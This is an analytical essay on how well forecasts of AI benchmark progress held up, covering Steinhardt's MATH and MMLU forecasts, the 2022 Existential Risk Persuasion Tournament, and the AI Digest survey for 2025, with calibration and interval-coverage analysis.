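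Steinhardt correctly expected general improvements to language models to matter more on MMLU than anything aimed at the test. GPT-4 set the record after seeing five example questions, without special training, written-out reasoning or a search through documents. He had given only a 20% chance that document search would play a part. He had also given a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4's training data did that.

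Steinhardt graded his reasoning as good but not great on MATH and fairly good on MMLU, and those grades seem fair. The list of improvements was useful even where individual numbers were wrong, because it made a 20-point gain look ordinary.

### How hard were these results to cover?

The forecasts look less skilful when compared with a very simple method. In July 2022 the MATH record was 50.3% and could not fall, so the next result had to lie between 50.3% and 100%. A forecaster who knew only this and spread the probability evenly over that range would have given a central 80% interval of about 55% to 95%, barely wider than Steinhardt's 55% to 90%. The result would have fallen at the 39th percentile. On MMLU, the same method gives a 50% interval of about 76% to 92%, compared with his 77% to 89%, and the result falls at the 58th percentile.

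Steinhardt's analysis improved modestly on the even spread. Judging by the percentiles he published, he gave scores near the MATH result about 20% more probability than the even spread would have, and scores near the MMLU result about 15% more. His main advantage over Hypermind on MMLU was that he treated a large gain as a real possibility, which the even spread does automatically. The even spread would do badly on a benchmark where the top score didn't change, so its success here partly reflects a year of fast progress.

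Both results also depended on GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it a few months later, both scores would probably have been lower and might have landed near the bottom of Steinhardt's intervals. His two hits are therefore weaker evidence than two independent tests would be.

### The 2024 and 2025 questions

Hypermind's original contest still had two dates left, June 2024 and June 2025. The prize money rose to $12,000 for 2025, so forecasters had the most to gain from the questions about that year. In 2021 the crowd's central forecasts for MATH were 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt described the crowd's range for 2025 as roughly 40% to 60% but didn't attach a probability to it. The cap on width may have narrowed that range.

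The 69.6% score in 2023 already guaranteed that the 2024 and 2025 forecasts would be too low, because the record cannot fall. The 2024 result had to be at least 38.6 points above the central forecast, and the 2025 result had to be above the entire forecast range.

Neither Hypermind nor Steinhardt appears to have published official scores for the last two rounds, so the final errors are less certain. Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) put the score at 90% in June 2024 but did not name the model. The 2025 result has a firmer minimum, because Barnett's separate question settled at 94.8% on January 1, 2025, and the June 2025 record cannot have been lower if the same scores counted for both questions. LLM Stats' *MATH Leaderboard* lists 97.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini but gives no date. On these figures, the 2021 central forecasts were too low by about 59 points for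 2024 and at least 42.8 for 2025.

Later forecasts for the same dates were much closer.

| MATH forecast | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | 31% | 52% |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | 83% | 88% |
| Metaculus crowd, August 2023 | 88.9% | |
| Metaculus crowd, later and undated | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| Best available score | About 90% | At least 94.8% |

The years for the undated row are the most likely reading of the question page. Nearly all of the correction came between the first two rows, after Minerva. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for June 2024 had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%, so a score of 90% would fall between the two. These forecasts succeeded two years ahead, but they do not make up for the misses of the 2021 intervals. By 2022 a model had already solved half the problems, and the remaining uncertainty was about how quickly it would approach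 the ceiling.

### Does a score with a calculator count?

In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The score came too late for the 2023 question but could have counted for the 2024 one. Readers of *AI forecasting two years in* disagreed about whether it should count.

The rules for MATH let a model use scratch space and train on anything except the test set, but did not mention calculators or code. The MMLU rules, set out in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, do not mention tools either. Steinhardt was to settle ambiguous cases on MATH, which he admitted was awkward because he was also forecasting the result.

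A commenter who had helped collect MATH's human scores said that answers found by running code should not count. The people who took the test had no calculators, and the competitions behind many of the problems ban them. The commenter also thought that testing answers by brute force does not measure problem-solving. The commenter cited a clarification from early 2022, but it was in the comments on Barnett's question, not in the rules that Steinhardt's forecasters had read. The same commenter did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the original exams allow them.

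Others replied that a benchmark meant to track what AI can do should include the tools AI will use. One argued that the distinction was artificial, since a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model and a model could in theory contain its own calculator. The commenter answered that a human brain also computes, yet everyone understands what "no calculators" means on an exam.

The objection to counting scores obtained with code is persuasive as an argument about what MATH should measure, but weaker as a reading of the rules. In his July 2022 forecast, Steinhardt treated calculators as a possible source of improvement and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one if a large lab published on mathematics at all. He evidently thought such scores were eligible. Forecasters who assumed they were not were predicting a different quantity.

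The choice doesn't change the result for the 2021 intervals, which were too low either way, but it matters for better forecasts. If the 84.3% score had appeared by June 30, 2023 and counted, it would have been just above Steinhardt's 80th percentile, still inside his 80% interval. It would also have been above the Metaculus crowd's 75th percentile and 20 points above Hypermind's July median, so Hypermind might well have missed MATH too.

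A different rule, about training data, did affect the 2023 result. Lightman's team had also trained a second model to check solutions step by step and pick the best, which raised the score by about 10 points, to roughly 80%. That score did not count because the checking model had learned from data that the question did not allow. Steinhardt's interval would have covered it too. For the 2024 question, the Metaculus crowd's July 2022 median was 83%. The record had passed that median by August 2023, ten months early, if code counted. Without code, the record was 69.6%, still 13 points short.

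## How did experts' and superforecasters' forecasts from 2022 turn out?

In the second half of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions) answered the same benchmark questions in a large forecasting tournament. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer. The experts' 90% ranges appear to have contained all four AI results that the organizers singled out in 2025. The superforecasters' ranges contained three of the four, two of them narrowly.

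### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The main questions concerned the chance of a global catastrophe or human extinction by 2100, and the institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. Some of the 172 questions, including several on AI benchmarks, had much earlier dates. The institute planned to use the short-run questions to check whether people who forecast well in the short run hold particular views about the long run. The institute reports that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although some of its posts swap the last two numbers. The experts worked on various global risks, and only some specialised in AI.

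Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives this slow feedback as one reason why ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for such questions. The organizers therefore rewarded accuracy but also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast.

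Participants went through four stages. Steinhardt, who later compared their forecasts with his own, dated the typical first-stage forecast to July and the typical final one to October. In between, participants argued in teams, mostly in written comments, and each team summarised its main arguments. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates.

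For questions with a numerical answer, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The Forecasting Research Institute combined these by taking the group's median answer at each percentile, according to its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. So a group's 90% range runs from its median 5th percentile to its median 95th, and is usually narrower than pooling the individual forecasts would make it. But because participants typed in percentiles, they could make a forecast as wide or as lopsided as they liked, which Hypermind's form had prevented in 2021.

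Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timelines forecasts with the institute, lists only 5 to 9 domain experts per question, compared with 27 to 34 superforecasters. If the benchmark questions drew similar numbers, two or three experts could have moved the expert median a long way.

### How much probability did they give to the results?

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its scoring of the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The paper gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to four AI results.

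| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH record for 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU record for 2024 | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY record for 2024 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension of long texts. Participants also forecast the year in which AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for secondary school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

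The percentages are almost certainly the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one or, for the Olympiad, at least as early. The probability of any exact score on MATH would be tiny, because a score can take thousands of values.

The experts' percentiles for MATH support this reading. Steinhardt listed their median as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%, so they had put 45% of their probability on the 15 points in between, or about 3% on each point. If they spread it evenly, they gave a 21.4% chance to scores above 89.5%, which is very close to the roughly 90% that models had reached by June 2024.

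Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures of this kind average 50%. A higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate forecast. Someone who predicted 100% on every benchmark would have given nearly all their probability to results at least as high as the actual ones, and would have been badly wrong. Both groups' averages were well below 50%, and so were all eight individual figures, which means every result was higher, or came earlier, than either group's central forecast.

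Participants forecast the benchmark records for 2024 and 2030. The 2025 dates in accounts of the tournament come from the Olympiad and from the scoring, which covers 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Steinhardt compared the 2024 forecasts with Metaculus forecasts for June 30, 2024, and a MATH record of about 90% fits that date. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025. Assuming an even spread, as above, the experts had given only about a 6% chance to a score that high, so the institute probably used a score from some months earlier. The experts' 90% range would have contained either score.

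### Were the results inside the 90% ranges?

All four results were on the fast side of the forecasts, so each was inside a group's 90% range if the group had given at least a 5% chance to a result that high or that early. All four were inside the experts' ranges. The three benchmark results were also inside the superforecasters' ranges, with MATH at about their 91st percentile and MMLU at about their 93rd. The Olympiad gold medal came earlier than the superforecasters' range, since they had given only a 2.3% chance to one by 2025.

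The test is exact if the institute's figures are medians of the individual probabilities. Then a figure of 5% or more means that at least half of the group had a 95th percentile at or above the result, so the group's median 95th percentile was too. If the figures are averages, a few forecasters who gave high probabilities could have raised one above 5% even though the result was above the group's range. For example, nine forecasters at 2% and one at 59% average 7.7%. The superforecasters' figure for MMLU is low enough that averaging could have had this effect.

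The groups' 50% ranges look much worse than their 90% ranges. The superforecasters' 50% ranges contained none of the four results. The experts' contained the QuALITY result, and the MMLU result was right on the edge. Across both groups, the 90% ranges contained the result in seven of eight cases, almost exactly the nominal level, so someone who checked only those ranges could easily conclude that the forecasts were fine.

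### Narrower ranges in a better place

The superforecasters' initial forecasts were much lower than their final ones. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was 55%. A record of about 90% would have been 35 points above that. The interval score adds a penalty of 700 points for a miss that size, seven times the total score of an interval from 0% to 100%.

Steinhardt attributed the superforecasters' low range to their failure to predict Minerva, which Google announced at about the time the first forecasts were due. He acknowledged that some of them may have run out of time, and that the experts, whose first forecasts for MATH were much higher, may have heard the news sooner. Not knowing about Minerva explains a low median better than it explains such a short upper tail, because a forecaster who had not heard of it in July 2022 could still have given more than a 5%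 chance to a score above 55% two years later.

By the final stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH had risen by more than 30 points, to somewhere between 88.9% and 95%. That range follows from Steinhardt's comparison with Metaculus. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for June 2024 was 88.9%. The crowd gave about a 25% chance to a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and 15% to a score above the experts', which was 95%. On MMLU, the crowd gave even odds that the record would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile was close to the crowd's median of 90.2%.

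The experts' final forecasts gave more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters' to a MATH record at least as high as the actual one, and more than three times as much on MMLU. This was because the experts' medians were higher. Steinhardt noted that the experts had left less distance between the median and the 95th percentile than the superforecasters had, which would have made high results less likely if the two groups' medians had been the same.

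The superforecasters' main error was expecting progress to be too slow, rather than making their ranges too narrow. If every forecast were a bell curve, the four results would be on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' medians and 0.75 above the experts'. (For the Olympiad, "above" means earlier.) Doubling the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts would have brought the Olympiad result inside their 90% range, but all four results would still have been above their medians.

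In 2023, before any of these questions had resolved, Steinhardt judged that the superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low and that the experts had probably underestimated the chance of extreme results. He was right about the superforecasters. His suspicion about the experts may still prove correct on other questions, but these results give it little support because only the Olympiad result was near the edge of their ranges.

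### What changed the forecasters' minds?

Discussion seems to have changed forecasts less than news did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views on the big risks, even though participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. The superforecasters changed their MATH forecast greatly between July and October, and the obvious cause is a published score. One forecaster cited Steinhardt's write-up of the 2022 misses as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

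The superforecasters had other warnings too. In the arguments that Hadshar collected from the teams' summaries on AI timelines, one team mentioned that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones faster than expected, and another wrote that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term advances. The superforecasters knew that earlier forecasts had been too low but not how far to raise their own, and they evidently did not raise them enough.

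Participants also predicted the cost of the most expensive AI training run, and discussion may even have made the experts' forecast worse. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, reports that both groups expected only about $100 million to $180 million for 2030. Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's data pointed out that the experts started far above the superforecasters and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that the forecast of training costs for 2024 was already wrong, and that the price of computing power was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

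### Were the experts better, or just more optimistic?

The AI experts in the tournament were not a random sample of their field. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about advanced AI is common in that community. People with that worry might expect faster progress on everything. If so, the experts' higher forecasts would be due more to who signed up than to their expertise.

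Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, so the experts' higher benchmark forecasts probably did not come only from their general outlook. With so few experts per question, though, it is hard to generalize to AI researchers as a whole. The four results also overlap heavily, since two measure competition mathematics and all four rose with the same general advances in language models.

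The domain experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

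Different specialists made these forecasts, so the pattern doesn't reflect one group's habit. But it does weaken the general advice to trust experts over superforecasters. An organization that followed that advice on all these questions would have had better forecasts for MATH but worse ones for hydrogen.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 resolved questions, which also covered nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

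Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule in effect gives an unlikely event a 0% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the rule gets a perfect score, and a forecaster who sensibly gave the event a 3% chance scores slightly worse. This makes the rule look good over a few years, but it would score very badly the first time such an event occurred.

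A forecaster using the rule in October 2022 would have predicted that Minerva's 50.3% on MATH would still be the record in 2024, which was about 40 points too low. Extending the trend in a straight line, at the pace of about 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt had measured in July 2022, would have put the record above 100% before the end of 2023. A forecaster would have needed to allow for both the trend and the ceiling. The rules' good record on the 38 questions therefore doesn't justify using either of them unaltered on a benchmark.

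Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than being an expert or a superforecaster did. The median of the participants' forecasts on each question was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. The medians also did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. On the AI questions, most participants' forecasts were too low, so the median was too low as well.

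## Were one-year forecasts for the end of 2025 calibrated?

In the winter of 2024–25, 421 people took a survey on how AI would progress by the end of 2025. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one, whereas forecasts in the earlier rounds were consistently too low. Many respondents also gave 80% intervals, and about 81% of these contained the result, which is very close to perfect calibration but based on only five results. One of the two accurate medians also combined one group's forecasts that were far too low with another's that were too high.

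### Who took part

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, while people were debating whether AI progress was stalling. AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, ran it with researchers from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Every question was optional. Forecasts were private by default, but people who scored well could appear on a public leaderboard.

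The organizers recruited mostly through their Twitter account, newsletter and personal networks. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that several well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have drawn in those researchers' followers. A forum post, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)*, also urged readers to take part before the deadline.

The respondents were therefore nothing like a random sample. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction.

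People who expect human-level machines by 2030 will tend to forecast high benchmark scores. This might make them too optimistic in an ordinary year but would help them in a year of fast progress, so their results are weak evidence of how forecasters with more typical views would have done. Within the survey, however, respondents with this view gave higher forecasts than the rest but scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions. The difference in scores was small enough to be chance.

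### The five benchmarks

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system that beats the expert scores above 1. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and the fastest human teams took from 2 minutes to 25 hours to solve one. OSWorld tests everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and computer science students completed 72.4% of them. FrontierMath contains several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days.

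| Benchmark | Record shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

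The median forecast for RE-Bench was very close to the reported score, but that score is less certain than the other results. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would mean the median forecast was too low. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects they hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

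### 684 intervals but five results

Converted back into counts, the percentages mean that 557 of the 684 intervals, or 81%, contained the result. If the intervals were independent tests, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about three points, and 81% would be strong evidence of good calibration.

The intervals are far from independent tests, because all 132 for FrontierMath were judged against the same result, 40.7%. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected the FrontierMath record to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and in hindsight still thought a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable. If the record had reached 75% and only a fifth of the FrontierMath intervals had included it, the pooled share of intervals containing the result would have been about 70%, and the same forecasts would have looked overconfident.

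The 81% average across respondents is encouraging, but individual respondents could still differ widely. If half of them captured all five results in their intervals and the other half captured three, the average would be 80%, even though the second group was overconfident or unlucky.

Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid interval, which required two extra numbers. Those who did may have been more careful than the rest, or more used to thinking in probabilities.

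Epoch AI's coverage table also doesn't give the intervals' widths, so it doesn't show whether they were narrow enough to be useful. For comparison, a crude method that did well in 2023 spreads the probability evenly between the current record and the maximum. Starting from the records known in early December 2024, with 1.82 as the maximum for RE-Bench, this method would have put all five results between about the 39th and 73rd percentiles, so both its 50% and 80% intervals would have covered all of them. But its 80% interval for FrontierMath, for example, would have run from about 12% to 90%, which is so wide that it is nearly useless as a forecast.

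The even spread's median would also have been closer to the actual result than the survey's on Cybench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but farther away on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. As in 2023, this partly reflects a year of fast progress, but it still makes the 81% less impressive.

The survey has no crowd interval to compare with those from 2022, because its combined forecast is only the median of respondents' medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anyone with each respondent's full distribution could pool them and check five crowd intervals, which would be a much more direct comparison with Hypermind's two hits out of four.

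### A late change to the OSWorld result

The 85.8% figure for OSWorld is probably out of date. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6% in a later edit. The appendix with the coverage figures still refers to 66.3%, and the edit note doesn't mention a recount.

Coverage of the new result is probably lower. The median forecast was 60%, so 72.6% is twice as far from it as the old result was, and intervals that ended at 70% contained the old result but not the new one. The pooled figure can't change much, though. If only 70% of OSWorld intervals contained 72.6%, the same share as on Cybench, the pooled figure would fall from 81% to 78.5%.

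The company Simular (2025) announced the higher score on December 16, about two weeks before the deadline. Its system made ten attempts at each task, five with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model briefly described what each attempt had changed on the screen, and another compared these descriptions and chose the best attempt. Single attempts with GPT-5 succeeded 62.6% of the time, and choosing among ten raised this to 69.9%. Adding Opus 4.5 brought the score to 72.6%. A good part of the record came from making many attempts and selecting among them, as with Minerva's majority voting in 2022.

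Whether extra attempts should count depends on how the system chooses among them. The survey's organizers refused to count one SWE-bench Verified score because it was the best of five attempts, chosen using the benchmark's hidden tests, which a working programmer wouldn't have. Simular's system had to choose without seeing how its attempts were scored, so its score doesn't have this problem. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* took its answer from AI Digest and resolved to the range from 70% to 80%, which fits a best score of 72.6% but not 66.3%.

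Comparing the starting score with the final one is harder because OSWorld changed during the year. XLANG, the group that maintains it, fixed more than 300 problems with the tasks and their scoring. An update in July changed most of the tasks, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live web pages. The rise from 24.5% to 72.6% therefore reflects both better systems and changes to the test, and a forecaster in December 2024 had little chance of predicting those changes.

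Forecasters disagreed mostly about what kind of test OSWorld was. According to Epoch AI, those with high forecasts saw it as an engineering problem that effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought it required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. Simular's agent, for instance, could write code to edit files when that was easier than clicking.

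A smaller crowd did better on this question. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024), the median forecast was 70.8%, and the middle half ran from 62.3% to 80.1%, a range that contains both the old result and the new one. However, only ten people had made forecasts, and they may have known more than the survey's respondents because the question stayed open until the end of 2025.

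### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench too high

The survey's worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points below the result. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating from earlier progress. Many also expected labs to withhold high scores that might attract scrutiny, and overestimated how much this would lower the highest published score.

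The record shown to respondents, 35% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also wrong. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but the organizers didn't know this while the survey was running. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points over the stated record. Adding the same gain to the true record would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the miss. Not everyone forecast by adding points to the current score, but the outdated record could easily have lowered the median forecast by several points.

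The result also doesn't cover all 40 original tasks, which the organizers had said they would use. Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, or 82%. This hardly matters, because the score would still have been 80% if the model had failed the missing task.

The Cybench result was 20 points above the crowd's median, but 70% of the intervals contained it, so many respondents must have set their upper ends at least that far above the median. Low central estimates seem to have been a bigger problem on Cybench than narrow intervals.

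For SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the median forecast of 88% was higher than the result of 80.9%. Respondents with high forecasts argued that the tasks suited reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and that labs put special effort into this benchmark because they advertise their scores on it. Others pointed out that scores usually approach the maximum soon after they start to climb steeply. Epoch AI's analyst thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%.

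Flawed questions probably don't explain the shortfall, since Epoch AI estimates the error rate at between 5% and 10%. But Epoch AI also found that only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it had run. The median respondent had expected a single system to score slightly higher than that.

Here too the starting score may have misled respondents, this time upwards. Late respondents saw a record of 71.7%, OpenAI's reported score for its new model o3. This was the best-of-five score that Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count. The best eligible score in December was 62%. Early respondents saw a record of 55%, and some of the lower forecasts were based on that, so the errors partly cancelled.

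*AI 2027* overshot in the same way. It predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). This is weak confirmation at best, because some of the people who wrote the scenario also helped run the survey and took part in it. Eli Lifland, the forecaster who had reviewed his own 2021 misses, was in charge of settling the survey's questions and choosing its scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

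### What o3 did to the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, in the middle of the survey. It reported that the model had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The organizers scored 413 people, of whom 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 afterwards.

Epoch AI puts the median FrontierMath forecast from before o3's announcement about 30 percentage points below the final result and the median from after it about 10 points above, which works out at roughly 11% and 51%. (Epoch AI writes "30%", but it must mean percentage points, because o3's 24% had already passed the early median.) Most of the early forecasts were too low within weeks, although they were for a year ahead.

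The combined median of 40% was within a point of the result only because there happened to be about one respondent who forecast before the announcement for every two who forecast after it. The early FrontierMath forecasts alone would have failed about as badly as the MATH forecasts from 2021, and the median of the late ones alone would have been too high. The 76.5% coverage also combines the two groups, and presumably a smaller share of the early intervals contained the result.

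Part of the later overshoot may come from a change of evaluator. OpenAI measured the score of about 24% itself, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose scores are often somewhat lower. In Epoch AI's own tests, the highest score for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who started from 24% was therefore about 5 points too high on the scale used to resolve the question, which is half of the late group's error. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 questions held back for testing.

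The rest of the error looks like an overreaction to one impressive result, a mistake Epoch AI's analyst also admits to making. FrontierMath's difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to what models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. About a quarter of the problems are undergraduate level, half are graduate level and a quarter are research level, so a model that could do graduate mathematics might have been expected to score about 75%.

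After the announcement, respondents gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath and generally on the other benchmarks too. This probably worsened the crowd's overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. The crowd's forecast for Cybench was too low, so any increase there would have made it more accurate.

### Revenue was harder to cover

The respondents did much worse at forecasting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of 111 intervals contained it, the lowest coverage in the survey.

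An outdated starting point was also partly to blame here. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, in which OpenAI's figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Epoch AI found little sign that respondents had misread the question as asking about total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year, although the other 22 were too vague to tell.

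The gap between revenue and the benchmarks is partly arithmetic. Cybench scores cannot exceed 100%, so a respondent with a median of 62% and an upper end of 85% covered the result. Revenue has no maximum, and a respondent with a median of $16 billion had to allow for nearly twice that. Respondents may have found it harder to set sensible ranges for a quantity that could multiply than for a percentage.

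Respondents overestimated the answer to the last numerical question, on public opinion. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. It fell inside 73.0% of the 111 intervals. Adding this question and the one on revenue to the five benchmarks lowers pooled coverage to 77.5%, which is still close to 80%. Revenue accounts for most of the drop.

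### Forecasters who expected too much

Ajeya Cotra registered forecasts in the same survey on December 13, 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Cotra later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, but that the revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. Cotra noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

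Forecasters did not always underestimate benchmark progress. Cotra made forecasts before o3 and was still too high even on Cybench, where the crowd was 20 points too low. Epoch AI reports that Cotra finished third, so these were not careless forecasts.

One possible explanation is that experienced forecasters overcorrected for the earlier misses. Cotra felt she had underestimated benchmarks in previous years, though she had no registered forecasts to prove it. Three AI Futures Project staff members who disclosed their names also finished in the top 41. They did particularly well on Cybench, but each did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where progress was slower than they had expected.

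Bolder public forecasts for 2025 missed by more. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such forecasts, includes a prediction that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The highest score it lists is 37.2%. People who collect predictions are more likely to notice striking ones, so the collection is weak evidence about the average forecaster.

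Cotra and the AI Futures Project's staff were also forecasting the same five results, and they belong to a small community whose members read each other's work. Their overshoots show that forecasters don't always guess too low, but don't establish that the bias had reversed. Weeks after forecasting 2026, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the new forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

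## How are forecasts for the end of 2026 faring?

With a few weeks left, most forecasts for the end of 2026 look too low. Results have passed most of the central estimates for benchmarks. But few of these forecasts came with published intervals, and results have definitely fallen outside only two benchmark intervals. The time-horizon forecast that Cotra described in March as much too conservative is too close to call.

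### What can be checked before the deadline?

If a benchmark record is already above a forecast's interval in October, the forecast has missed, because a record cannot fall. Other forecasts cannot be scored yet, because a record below the interval may still rise into it and a record inside the interval may still rise above it.

Early reviews of these forecasts look lopsided because a result can be counted as above its interval before the year ends, but not as below it. Suppose a calibrated forecaster publishes central 80% intervals for 20 benchmarks. On average, two results will end up above their intervals and two below. A reader who checks in October might find one or two above. Since those are the only misses so far, the forecaster looks too cautious. The right comparison is with the 10% chance that each result ends up above its interval, not the 20% chance that it misses on either side.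 If the results were independent, five or more of the 20 would end up above only about 4% of the time, so five misses by October would be evidence of a problem.

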